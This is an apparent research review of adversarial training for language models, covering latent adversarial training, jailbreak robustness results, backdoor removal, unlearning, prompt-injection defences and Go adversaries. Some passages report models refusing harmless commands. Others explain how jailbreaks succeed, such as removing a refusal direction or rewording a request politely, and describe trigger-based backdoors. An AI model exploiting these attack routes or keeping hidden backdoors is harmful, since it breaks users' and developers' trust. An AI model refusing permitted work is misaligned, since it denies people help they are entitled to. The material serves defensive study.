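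In the third task, Casper and colleagues taught Llama 2 7B a mixture of good and bad replies, along with eight keywords that each triggered a nonsense sentence. They then trained it further on good replies only, perturbing layer 4 of 32. They did this twice, with the same keywords but different collections of conversations. LAT removed the backdoors better than embedding attacks with one collection and worse with the other, and the researchers don't know why.

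In some of these runs, the backdoor became stronger. This happened with all three methods, including random perturbations, so the adversary can't be the whole cause. Further training without any perturbation might have had the same effect, but the experiment didn't test this. Whatever the cause, a developer who trains a model this way may strengthen a backdoor without noticing, since the only test that would reveal it requires the trigger.

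### Targeted attacks

Raising the loss on a refusal is a vague aim for an attacker, because gibberish achieves it as well as a harmful answer does. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, direct the attack towards particular bad behaviour. Write h for the hidden state of a harmful request, r for a refusal and t for a harmful reply. The attacker chooses δ to minimise

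−log p(t | h + δ) − log(1 − p(r | h + δ))

and training then adjusts the weights to minimise

−log p(r | h + δ) − log(1 − p(t | h + δ)) + utility term

The second line is the first with r and t swapped, plus a utility term computed on ordinary requests without any attack. For Llama 2, this term trains the model on good answers from a public collection of conversations. For Llama 3, it penalises any change in the model's next-token probabilities on such conversations, which preserved the model's abilities better.

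Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector at every token position, called the residual stream. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb this stream at four layers spaced roughly evenly through the network, with a separate l2 limit at each layer. The jailbreak experiments use layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, and optimise the four perturbations jointly. The attacker may perturb only the prompt positions. The attacker and the model work with different replies, so perturbing the reply positions would alter different text from the text that training scores.

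The jailbreak experiments combine LAT with attacks on token embeddings. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. In a prefilled reply, the attacker has written the first words. The last column gives results for an attack that adds GCG to a prompt full of examples of compliance.

| Training | MMLU score | PAIR | Prefilled reply | GCG | Many examples with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 16.5% |
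| Refusals, no attacks | 63.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Refusals, with embedding and hidden-layer attacks | 61.3% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 0% |

Training against the combined attacks clearly adds robustness beyond plain refusal training, but it lowers the MMLU score by 2.6 points. We can't tell how much of the added robustness comes from perturbing the hidden layers, because the table has no Llama 3 row for embedding attacks alone. It has one for Llama 2, where training against embedding attacks had already reduced the success rates of PAIR to 3.0%, prefilled replies to 4.3% and GCG to 1.9%. Adding LAT gave the best average robustness, but there were only a few points left to gain. It also lowered the score for open-ended conversation from 0.622 to 0.586 out of 1, while the model answered slightly more harmless requests.

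These rates depend strongly on the program that judges the replies. With the HarmBench judge, PAIR's success rate against Llama 3 without the adversarial training is 54.0% rather than 8.9%, though Sheshadri and colleagues report that the ranking of the methods stays similar. They also jailbroke their own Llama 3 model by hand, with a question presented as history homework.

LAT takes far less computation than discrete search. The combined method used nine times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, while R2D2 used 6,558 times as many. R2D2 took about 36 times as many processor-hours as the combined method.

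Sheshadri and colleagues also tried an untargeted attack, which only steered the model away from refusing. Training against it harmed general ability less than training against the targeted attack. The resulting model was similarly or slightly less robust to most attacks, but much less robust to GCG and prefilled replies. This difference makes sense because GCG and prefilled replies both push the model to begin a compliant answer, as the targeted training attack does.

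### Backdoors with unknown triggers

The organisers of a public competition had trained each of five models to give harmful answers when the prompt contained a secret keyword. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove these backdoors without using the keywords. They used preference training towards harmless replies, with and without LAT at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. A separate model then scored the replies to prompts that contained the keyword, giving safer replies higher scores.

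| Keyword | Before training | Preference training | Preference training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 |

Preference training alone left four of the backdoors working to some extent and slightly strengthened the fifth, which used the keyword CalatheaOrnata. Before training, the five models scored between 1.3 and 3.4 on prompts without a keyword. LAT brought three of the four models in the table to about their own earlier score or above it.

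The researchers repeated the experiment with approximate keywords that a competitor had reconstructed. These helped LAT a little more, and they helped preference training alone on some models, but not enough. On CalatheaOrnata, the score with these keywords was −12.7 without LAT and 2.4 with it.

The side effects were mostly small. LAT lowered MMLU scores by a point or less in nine of the ten comparisons and by 2.3 points in the tenth. Scores on prompts without the keyword were usually a little lower than after preference training alone, though still higher than before any training.

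Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT on five backdoors for which the developers didn't know the trigger keyword but knew roughly what the backdoor would do. All five unlock harmful answers to requests, and the training data contained harmful answers for the attacker to aim at. This evidence is narrower than their suggestion that LAT solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears.

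### Unlearning

Unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues first tried to make Llama 2 forget Harry Potter. In their version of an earlier method, the model learns a bland rewrite of the books and to predict the original text badly. LAT adds an attacker that perturbs the hidden layers to help the model recall the original text, and the model is trained to suppress that recall despite the perturbation.

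On a scale from 0 to 1, the original model's familiarity with the books was 0.575 when the prompt included a summary of them. Unlearning reduced this to 0.116, and adding LAT reduced it to 0.039. When the questions were in Spanish, LAT lowered familiarity from 0.038 to 0.012. LAT also lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points.

They then tried to remove knowledge that could help with biological or cyber attacks from Zephyr 7B. The test questions had four options each, so guessing scores 25%. One method, gradient ascent, lowered the biology score from 62.5% to 37.4% on its own. Adding LAT lowered it to 26.9%, close to guessing.

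The researchers then retrained the model on two examples of the forgotten material for up to 20 steps. The biology score rose to 63.0% without LAT, slightly above the original, and to 55.4% with it. Averaged over the methods and both subjects, this retraining recovered 74.7% of the lost score without LAT and 59.9% with it. Two examples can't teach a model much biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights when the model scored close to guessing, though LAT made it somewhat harder to recover.

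Advocates of LAT hope that it works by removing the circuits behind bad behaviour, whereas ordinary fine-tuning only suppresses them. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support this but do not confirm it. The retraining results suggest that, at least for knowledge, LAT still mostly suppresses the circuits rather than removing them.

### What "unforeseen" covers

Casper and colleagues present LAT as a defence against failures that developers haven't identified. Developers don't need an input that triggers the failure, but they still have to specify the rest of the objective. For untargeted LAT, that means a layer, a norm, a radius and examples with the right output. Targeted LAT also requires examples of the bad behaviour.

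Suppose a backdoor makes a coding assistant insert a security flaw whenever a certain company's name appears. Targeted LAT with a collection of harmful chat replies would steer the model towards recipes for explosives and never towards flawed code. Untargeted LAT on coding examples would do a little better, since flawed code can raise the loss on correct code. But nonsense can raise it too, and the search objective doesn't favour the flaw. A developer who suspected this backdoor could supply flawed code as targets, but then the failure would no longer be unforeseen.

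So LAT works better when a failure's cause is unknown than when its effect is unknown. This is still valuable because there are usually many more ways to trigger a harmful answer than kinds of harmful answer, and a developer can list the kinds far more easily than the triggers. The training examples also don't have to match the failure exactly. The unlearning methods used training documents about biology and cyber security, but their effect carried over to multiple-choice questions.

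The layer and the radius are harder to justify because nothing outside the model determines them. A limit of 8/255 on pixel changes means that people will rarely notice them, but a distance of 1 at layer 8 has no comparable meaning, so a developer has to choose it by trial. Casper and colleagues found LAT less predictable than input-space training and sensitive to the choice of layer. Sheshadri and colleagues also found it sensitive to the choice of layers, radii and data. If a developer tunes these settings on known attacks, the claim that LAT covers unknown attacks depends on the two kinds being similar.

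### States that no input produces

A stronger objection is that no prompt produces most of the values a hidden layer could take. At one layer of Llama 2 7B, the state of a 20-token prompt consists of 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers. Only about 10⁹⁰ such prompts exist, and each produces one state. Splitting every number's range in half divides the space of possible states into about 10²⁴⁶⁶⁰ boxes, so nearly all of them must be empty. A small ball around one prompt's state may contain no other prompt's state. Training against points in that ball could use up the model's capacity and make it less useful, to protect against cases that will never arise.

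Casper and colleagues accept that many hidden states are unreachable and regard this as a strength. The inputs they worry about are ones that the developer can't produce either, and a larger set has a better chance of including the states those inputs would cause. If the model behaves well at every state in the ball, it behaves well on every input x′ with

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε

however different x′ looks from x. Unreachable states can't invalidate this guarantee. They can only make it more expensive.

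Nobody can write a prompt today that puts a model in the state "this input contains the factors of RSA-2048", but people will be able to once somebody publishes the factors. A method restricted to states that current inputs can produce would miss the failure that motivated training against perturbed hidden layers.

Training on an attacked state can help even if no input produces that state. In the password example, h₂ is always 0 or 1, so no input gives it a value of 0.29. The training step at 0.29 still reduces the weight that the real trigger depends on.

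These replies work only if a good model can behave well at every state in the ball, which is Christiano's condition for pseudo-inputs. As with token embeddings, a large radius would let the attacker turn a question about bombs into one about cakes. Label invariance would then fail inside the network, where people can't inspect the altered state to see whether its label still fits. A targeted attack reduces this risk because it searches for states that lead to harmful replies, and a question about cakes wouldn't lead to one.

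Hubinger's formula would exclude impossible situations by giving them a probability of zero. LAT instead sets a hard limit on how far the activations can move, which is much easier to compute. As a cruder safeguard, Casper and colleagues also clip every perturbed activation to the range between the smallest and largest values in the current batch. ResNet-50's last convolutional block can't output negative numbers, so clipping at that layer rules out impossible states with negative activations. But the same range applies to all neurons, so a usually inactive neuron can still rise as high as the most active one.

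The experiments give some indirect evidence about the objection. Random perturbations of the same size also lead to unreachable states, but they helped less than LAT on images, so the gain comes from the search. The normalised distance follows the natural variation of the activations more closely, so it should produce somewhat more realistic states, but it made no clear difference. This is weak evidence against the objection, although a state can be impossible as a whole even when every neuron has a realistic value. Neither team ran the more convincing test of comparing LAT with a version restricted to reachable states.

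A commenter asked Jermyn whether a model might respond to this training by making its internals harder to attack instead of safer. It could do so without any intent to deceive, as Goodfellow and colleagues' networks did when they enlarged their activations until the perturbation no longer mattered. Jermyn agreed that this can happen, but thought that a strong enough Surgeon would favour real robustness. He also thought that LAT has to start early, because it can't repair a model that has already learned to deceive robustly.

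### Removing the refusal direction

A developer with a theory of how jailbreaks work can replace the search with a formula. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) introduces ReFAT, a method that relies on a direction in the hidden layers that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. This direction is usually calculated as the average hidden state for some harmful requests minus the average for some harmless ones. Removing it from the hidden state of a harmful request makes many chat models comply, and jailbreaks may work by doing much the same thing.

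Suppose the average state is (3, 1) for harmful requests and (0, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 0), so the refusal feature is the first coordinate. A request for bomb instructions might have the state (2.5, 0.4). In its simplest form, the attack sets the first coordinate to zero, which leaves (0, 0.4). Training then requires the model to refuse from that state, so it has to learn to recognise the harm from the remaining information.

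As the model trains, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests can change, so an attack computed once would go out of date. ReFAT therefore recomputes the refusal features every four training steps from 32 sampled harmful and harmless instructions. This keeps the attack matched to the current model, as fresh attacks do in ordinary adversarial training, but it needs no gradient search or perturbation radius. However, it relies on a stronger assumption, that jailbreaks work by hiding the refusal feature. ReFAT does not train the model against jailbreaks that work in other ways.

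LAT makes no assumption about directions, and it seems to change how a model represents refusal. In early 2025, researchers compared a model trained with LAT to one given ordinary safety fine-tuning and one trained against attacks on embeddings. Refusal appeared to be spread over more directions in the LAT model. The researchers then computed a refusal direction from each model and tested the effect of removing it from all three. Removing the LAT model's direction did the most damage to every model. The LAT model still refused most often under these attacks, which suggests that its refusals depend less on any single direction.

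## The parts of the objective that must still be written down

ReFAT replaces the search with a formula, but its developers still had to supply harmful requests and refusals. Every method for language models so far needs material of this kind. With x for a harmful prompt, t for a harmful reply and r for a safe one, the objective of CAT is roughly

min_θ E [ −log p(r | x + δ\*) + log p(t | x + δ\*) ] + utility term

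where δ\* is the change of size at most ε that makes t most likely. PGD finds δ\*, and training finds θ. People supply the rest, which Xhonneux and colleagues took from these places:

| Part | Source in CAT |
|---|---|
| Harmful prompts x | HarmBench's training set |
| Harmful replies t | The same set |
| Safe reply r | One sentence, "Sorry, I can't do that" |
| Radius ε | A separate choice for each model |
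| Utility term | A public collection of ordinary conversations, with weights and cut-offs partly from early experiments |

A better search can't correct a mistake in any of these. It only fits the model more closely to the mistake.

### The harmful reply

A targeted search looks only for changes that produce t, so narrow targets limit what it can find. The usual targets are replies that comply directly with the request, but real jailbreaks also elicit role-play, computer code and replies in other languages. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore drops the target. Its search learns a set of directions and adds them one at a time to the hidden state in an early layer. For each direction, it measures the change in a later layer's activations, averaged over a batch of harmful prompts. The search maximises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values)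 of the matrix whose columns are these average changes.

The nuclear norm is large when the changes are large and differ from each other. Two average changes of length 3 that point the same way give a norm of √18, or about 4.2, while two at right angles give 6. Averaging over prompts also favours directions with a consistent effect, because opposite changes on two prompts cancel. Training then requires the model to refuse under all the directions.

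On Llama 3 8B, the new method helped most clearly against an attack that disguises the request as code. A judge scored the harmfulness of the replies at 22.3 before training, 19.2 after targeted LAT and 8.3 after the new method. On the other six attacks, the two methods differed by less than 2.5 points. In a test on Qwen2.5, the 64 most dissimilar directions out of 512 protected the model as well as all 512, and a single targeted direction protected it less. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that the diversity of the directions matters rather than their number. But they didn't try 64 similar directions, so the test shows only that 64 are enough.

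Their search looks for any large change in the later layer and contains no definition of harm. It finds harmful behaviour because the prompts are harmful and the original model refuses most of them, and a large change to a refusal is often no longer a refusal. The prompts therefore have to specify the harm, as the target replies used to.

*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out the harmful prompts. It uses 66 statements about personality, such as "I choose words with care", and trains the model to agree with 45 and disagree with 21 while LAT pushes the model's hidden layers towards the opposite answer. On Llama 3 8B, this lowered GCG's success rate from 27% to 0% and PAIR's from 25% to 3%. The rates fell much less on Llama 2 7B, from 40% to 34% for GCG and from 15% to 11% for PAIR.

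Training Llama 3 with the answers reversed made it more vulnerable to TAP, an attack that searches through many rewordings. TAP succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 26% before training and 6% after training with the intended answers. The choice between "I agree" and "I do not agree" therefore specifies much of the objective, but not all of it, because even the reversed answers lowered GCG's success rate from 27% to 20%.

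### The safe reply

If the same sentence is the right reply to every harmful request, a model can satisfy the adversarial losses by replying to everything with that sentence, and only the utility term penalises this.

A person or a model has to write the varied set of refusals. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most earlier work trains on replies generated in advance by other models, such as GPT-4. It instead uses refusals and ordinary answers from the original version of the model being trained, which presumably keeps the new model closer to its usual behaviour. A developer who does this also accepts the original model's refusals as the standard for a good refusal.

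For prompt injection, nobody has to write the safe reply. The developer planted the injection in the training example, so the developer can take it out again. The right response to the attacked input is the one that the original model gives to the clean input:

p_ideal(reply | input with injection) = p_original(reply | input without injection)

Chen, Peng and colleagues, who developed SecPO, use this identity to correct a fault in the earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign. Meta-SecAlign's loss compares the model being trained with the original model on the same attacked input, to keep the model being trained useful. But the original model follows injections, so the comparison also keeps the model being trained close to the behaviour that training is meant to remove.

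For example, let a be the log odds of the right reply against the reply the attacker wants, and suppose the original model has a = −20 on the attacked input and a = 20 on the clean one. Both losses have the form −log σ(0.1 × (a − a₀)), where a₀ is the original model's value and σ is the logistic function. The size of each loss's gradient with respect to a is proportional to σ(−0.1 × (a − a₀)). At a = 0, the model in training is as likely to obey the injection as to ignore it. By then, this σ term has already dropped to 0.12 if a₀ = −20, but is still 0.88 if a₀ = 20.

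Among adversarially trained models, switching to the clean reference cut the success rates of three adaptive attacks by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. CAPO already avoids this fault, because its frozen copy receives the request without the attack. But jailbreaks have no equally reliable reference, because a harmful request is still harmful after GCG's string is removed, and the original model may answer it badly too.

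### The prompts

HarmBench tends to phrase its harmful requests as commands, beginning with words like "Tell me" or "Give instructions". The version of Zephyr trained with R2D2 refused the harmless command "Tell me a story", but Xhonneux and colleagues found that it would tell one if the request began "Could you please". It also answered a politely worded request for bomb instructions. The model had apparently learned to refuse commands, because in its training data the grammar of a request was a good guide to whether it was harmful.

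To measure this, they wrote 40 harmless commands and polite versions of the harmful requests. The R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of the harmless commands. CAT didn't lower the share answered by Gemma or Mistral, but it lowered Phi-3's from 97.5% to 65%. The polite harmful requests succeeded 12.5% of the time against the R2D2 model, compared with 52.5% without adversarial training, and 15% of the time against Mistral with CAT, compared with 42.5%. The judge missed several harmful answers, however. Even 12.5% is a poor result for the R2D2 model, because GCG never succeeded against it in the same paper.

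Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, trace such failures to the difference between two averages. Training minimises the worst-case loss averaged over a fixed set of prompts. What matters in use is the same loss averaged over all the prompts that people might naturally write:

training risk: average over the training set of max_δ L(x + δ)
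population risk: average over natural language of max_δ L(x + δ)

A model can therefore fail because the search missed a bad change near a training prompt, or because the training set contained no prompt like the one it receives. A stronger embedding attack reduces only the first kind of failure. Putting a request in the past tense or translating it exploits the training set's lack of similar prompts.

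Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), fills the gap by generating prompts from harmful replies. It uses a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right like an ordinary language model. It can therefore start from a reply and fill in a prompt that might have come before it. For each harmful behaviour in HarmBench's training set, Hu and colleagues gave the diffusion model a compliant reply and sampled 1,000 prompts. They kept the 16 that drew the most harmful responses from the model to be trained, for a total of 1,600 prompts across all behaviours. DAT then runs CAT's embedding attack on each prompt.

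The table shows attack success rates against Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful behaviours from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. The scrambling attack uses 1,000 random respellings of each request. The "any attack" column also includes the plain request, sampled 1,000 times. The last column is the score on XSTest's harmless requests, where higher is more helpful.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Scrambling | Sampled prompts | Any attack | XSTest |
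|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 0.66 |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 0.46 |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 0.44 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 0.46 |
| Sampled prompts, no embedding attack | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 0.54 |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 0.46 |

Three defences that had looked strong against GCG failed on most behaviours when the attacker used naturally worded prompts from the diffusion model. The test drew on 1,024 such prompts and counted a behaviour as broken if any prompt for it worked, so a single prompt succeeds less often than these figures suggest. DAT lowered the rate at which any attack succeeded to 36%, with the same loss of helpfulness as CAT. On Qwen2.5 14B, that rate was 18% for DAT, 93% for CAT and 75% for MixAT. However, DAT's XSTest score on that model fell from 0.75 to 0.46, while CAT's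 fell to 0.54.

Almost all of DAT's advantage is on sampled prompts, which came from the same sampling method as its training prompts. Against GCG and PAIR it did about as well as CAT. The tests also didn't include the past-tense and translated requests that motivated the method. Chen, Wang and colleagues tried translated requests on their own DAT-trained version of Llama 3, and the judge scored the harmfulness of its replies at 4.1, compared with 4.2 for LAT. On requests disguised as code, the scores were 19.0 for DAT and 19.2 for LAT. So DAT clearly covers the kind of rewording that a diffusion model produces, but there is little sign yet that it covers other kinds better than LAT does.

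The ablations support the split into two errors. Training on the sampled prompts without an embedding attack gave the best protection against sampled prompts, but scrambling still succeeded on 88% of behaviours. CAT alone was instead weak against sampled prompts. As the number of training prompts per behaviour rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of sampled prompts fell from 54% to 22%, while the XSTest score stayed near 0.4.

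The quality of the prompts mattered even more. Hu and colleagues trained one model on the best 16 of the 1,000 prompts for each behaviour and another on the worst 16, which had failed even against the undefended model. At equal helpfulness, the model trained on the best prompts withstood sampled prompts on 78% of behaviours, compared with 39% for the other. Training on a single good prompt per behaviour gave 46%. Filtering the prompts this way is therefore a search for bad inputs, run once against the original model. DAT combines a stored set of prompts with fresh attacks on their embeddings.

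This filtering weakens the paper's theoretical argument. Hu and colleagues prove that if the loss always lies between −M and M, the population risk differs from the risk on sampled prompts by at most 2Mη, where η is the average total variation distance between the real distribution of prompts for a harmful reply and the diffusion model's version. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of prompts. Even if the diffusion model were perfect, with η equal to 0, keeping only the best 1.6% of its prompts would raise η to 0.984. The bound would then be 1.97M, but the difference can't exceed 2M anyway, so the case for DAT depends on the paper's experiments.

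### Reweighting the prompts already there

WARDEN, from Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, changes how much each training example counts. CAT, CAPO and MixAT average the adversarial loss evenly over a batch. WARDEN instead takes the worst weighted average that stays close to the even one:

min_θ max_Q E_Q[L], over all Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ

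P gives every training example the same weight, Q is the adversary's choice of weights, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far Q departs from P. The optimal Q gives each example a weight proportional to exp(L/τ), so a smaller τ puts more of the weight on the hardest examples. With ρ = 0.1, a typical setting, the hardest tenth of the examples can receive at most about 26% of the weight.

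This is also a ball, but around the training data instead of an input. It contains no new prompts, because Q's divergence from P is infinite if Q gives any weight to a prompt outside the training set. WARDEN can therefore give more weight to a polite request that is already in the data, but it can't add one.

The method can set τ by solving for the best value on each batch or by learning it gradually. Zhang and colleagues tested the method with 40 HarmBench requests and four kinds of prompt: the plain request, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. The table shows the average attack success rate over the four, and the share of the 40 harmless commands from Xhonneux and colleagues that the model answered.

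| Model and base method | Choice of τ | Average ASR | Harmless commands answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, CAPO | Solved | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | Solved | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | Solved | 10.0% → 5.8% | 100% → 95% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | Solved | 6.3% → 4.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | Learned | 6.3% → 0% | 100% → 65% |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT | Learned | 3.1% → 1.3% | 90% → 100% |

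The gain for CAPO on Mistral is large and has little downside. Many of the other gains are small, given that a single request changes the score on each attack by 2.5 points. Results also vary between training runs. The CAT version of Llama 3 that its developers released scored 1.3%, while the version that Zhang and colleagues retrained as their baseline scored 6.3%, a bigger difference than several of WARDEN's gains.

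With a learned τ, no attack on Llama 3 succeeded, but the model refused more than a third of the harmless commands. Zephyr trained with CAPO refused more than half. CAPO uses no utility data, so only the tie to the original model balances the extra weight on the hardest harmful examples. That may explain the result on Zephyr, but not why Mistral was unharmed.

The radius of the new ball, ρ, must also be specified. On Mistral with CAPO, attacks succeeded least at ρ = 0.1, and larger values made the model easier to attack, plausibly because a few extreme examples then dominated training. When the parameter that controls τ was fixed at a poor value, attacks succeeded 53.6% of the time on average, more often than under CAPO without WARDEN. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting the attacks in the data doesn't guarantee robustness to very different attacks.

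### The radius

For images, the radius is the main part of the specification. Hu and colleagues nevertheless set the radius of the embedding attack to infinity, for both DAT and their CAT baseline, to have one fewer setting to tune. In practice they used 10⁷, which has the same effect. They limited the attack only by the number of steps, using 20 on Llama 3 and 40 for DAT on Qwen2.5. The step size was 0.1, compared with 0.001 or 0.0001 in the original CAT, so the attacker could apparently move much further.

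Training still worked at such distances, most likely because the attack is targeted, and turning a question about bombs into one about cakes would not bring it closer to its target. An untargeted attack with no radius would search for any input that makes a refusal unlikely. It would easily find the question about cakes, and training on that question would teach the model to refuse it.

When the developer supplies a harmful target, the norm specifies little of the objective and mostly sets how hard the training is. In Fu and Wang's linear model, a larger radius makes the model rely less on its prompt, regardless of what the prompt means. Xhonneux and colleagues varied the radius and the strength of CAPO's preference loss on Gemma, and the resulting models ranged from very robust but useless to slightly more useful than the original but less robust.

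The number of steps can play the same role. In a side experiment, Chen, Peng and colleagues inserted ten freely adjustable embeddings into each prompt injection and limited the attack to five or ten steps. At all three positions, using ten steps instead of five lowered both the attack success rate and the score on a test of general knowledge. With the embeddings between sentences, the general knowledge score fell from 45.2% to 25.9%. None of the six versions beat training on fixed text templates, which had an attack success rate of 1.8%. However, the attacks in that test were also fixed templates, and training on templates had done very badly against adaptive attacks, so the comparison doesn't rule out embedding attacks for this purpose.

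Replacing the radius with a step count means the objective no longer defines a fixed set of changes. A norm ball contains the same changes whatever the weights are, so a developer can claim robustness to everything inside it, and a critic can try to refute the claim. The points that 20 gradient steps can reach depend on the current weights and the details of the search, so "robust to 20 steps of this attack" describes a test without specifying which inputs are safe.

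An infinite radius also changes what counts as a search error. Inside a finite ball, a stronger search improves training by giving a better estimate of the worst case. With no limit, the worst case is a failure for every model, since an unlimited embedding attack eventually broke all the models that Xhonneux and colleagues tested. A perfect search would make the objective useless, so the training works only because the search stops early. The weakness of the search is therefore part of the specification, although the split into two errors treats it as something to reduce.

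### The utility term

The utility term has to define ordinary behaviour, and it can do so only for the requests in its data. Most ordinary conversations are very different from harmful ones. "Tell me how to kill a linux process", a harmless command from Xhonneux and colleagues, resembles a harmful request, and a collection of everyday chat may contain few requests like it. If training penalises every answer to a harmful request and includes hardly any harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, little prevents the model from learning to refuse those too.

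The most direct remedy is to add examples near the border. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained on 1,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, taken from the OR-Bench benchmark, and tested on others from the same benchmark. Llama 3 refused 10.0% of the test requests before training, 38.4% after LAT, 27.4% after DAT and 19.5% after their method. Part of their method's advantage may come from training on the same kind of request used in the test. Mistral refused fewer requests after DAT or either of two other defences than after their method.

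Border cases are also less useful as a test once they are in the training data. Hu and colleagues found that Circuit Breakers, a defence that disrupts the internal states behind harmful replies, kept an XSTest score of 0.67 on Llama 3, higher than any of the adversarially trained models. But its training data included XSTest, so they don't count the score as evidence of helpfulness. Scores also depend on how researchers measure them. The MixAT paper reports that Llama 3 without adversarial training answered 98% of XSTest's harmless requests, while Hu and colleagues scored the same model at 0.66, so comparisons are safest within one paper.

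The choice of test can hide over-refusal. MMLU is usually run without the chat template, the set of markers that identifies a user's message, so a developer who checks only the standard score isn't testing the model as chatbot users will encounter it. When Xhonneux and colleagues asked 5,700 MMLU questions with the template in place, the original Zephyr refused none, the version trained with CAT refused 217 and the R2D2 version refused 308.

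A developer who trains without a utility term still has to decide how much usefulness to keep. Le and colleagues use no ordinary conversations in training, and their main Llama 3 model did as well as the original on simple harmless requests. But on a harder set of harmless requests designed to look harmful, it refused 97.3%, hardly better than LAT's 99.6%. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), which uses the same approach, set how much usefulness to keep by stopping training at step 30, because the model then began to lose it.

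### Where the choices went

For almost every part of the objective, researchers have developed a method that omits it, but each of these methods still needed another part to define the failure or the right behaviour.

| Method | What it does without | What takes its place |
|---|---|---|
| DAT | A radius, and prompts written by people | Harmful replies, a diffusion model and a number of steps |
| Target-free LAT | Harmful replies | Harmful prompts that the original model refuses |
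| Personality training | Harmful prompts and replies | Statements about character and the right answer to each |
| SecPO | A written safe reply | The original model's answer to the clean input |

With images, the perturbation set, a ball of radius 8/255, defines what the attacker may do, and the original label defines what the model should answer. With language models, both are largely defined by the data and the target replies. DAT is the clearest example, because its list of harmful replies is used both to steer the attack and to generate the prompts. If nobody puts flawed code on that list, the diffusion model won't sample prompts that lead to it, and even an embedding attack with an infinite radius won't be optimised to produce it.

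## When failure is defined by a judge or cannot be checked

CAT's search targets harmful replies listed in advance. A developer can also leave the reply open, let the attacker submit anything the situation allows, and have a rule, a person or another model decide afterwards whether the defended model failed. This kind of objective requires no norm or target reply, but it is only as precise as the verdict. The verdict is exact in a board game and a matter of judgement for a harmful answer, while for deception there is no agreed test.

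### An exact verdict in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. The adversarial objective is precise because the rules define which moves an attacker may make and the final score determines who lost. The best programs also play far better than any human. Go is still not an easy case for adversarial training, which needs more than a precise objective.

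In 2023, researchers trained an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games, although the adversary loses to human amateurs. The adversary leads KataGo into building a ring of stones, and KataGo misjudges how close the ring is to capture. KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions that show this attack. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained that adversary further against the defended program and raised its win rate to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence had used.

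They also tried nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary until it stopped improving, and then the adversary trained against the new KataGo. As a third defence, they built a program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, to test whether the usual design caused the weakness. The table shows how new adversaries did against all three defences. "Visits" measure how much a program searches before each move, and more search makes it harder to beat.

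| Defence | New adversary | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | The last one in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | One trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | The same one | 4,096 | 4% |
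| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Nearly all the other attacks are variants of the ring. People find the differences subtle and can defend against each variant about equally well, but KataGo seems to have learned particular shapes instead of the general idea.

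The defences did make attacks require more computation, as the 4% shows, but the separately trained adversary still used less than 5% of the computation that had gone into its victim. The search supplied too few kinds of attack, and nothing was wrong with the loss function. Over the nine rounds, the search already took 18 times as much computation as the defence. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, so they think a large enough collection of attacks might still work.

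Even in Go, researchers have to define robustness. A robust program may still lose to a better player, so a loss alone doesn't show that a program lacks robustness. Tseng and colleagues used three definitions. The first depends on human judgement, because it requires that the program make no game-losing blunders that a human would avoid. Under the second, an adversary needs a lot of computation to learn to beat the program. Under the third, the program can overcome its weaknesses by searching more.

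### People as judges

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) uses a task where only people could judge whether the system had failed. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, which must not introduce an injury to any character. A second model, the classifier, estimates the probability that the sentence does so and blocks it if the estimate is too high. The system fails when the classifier lets through a sentence that introduces an injury.

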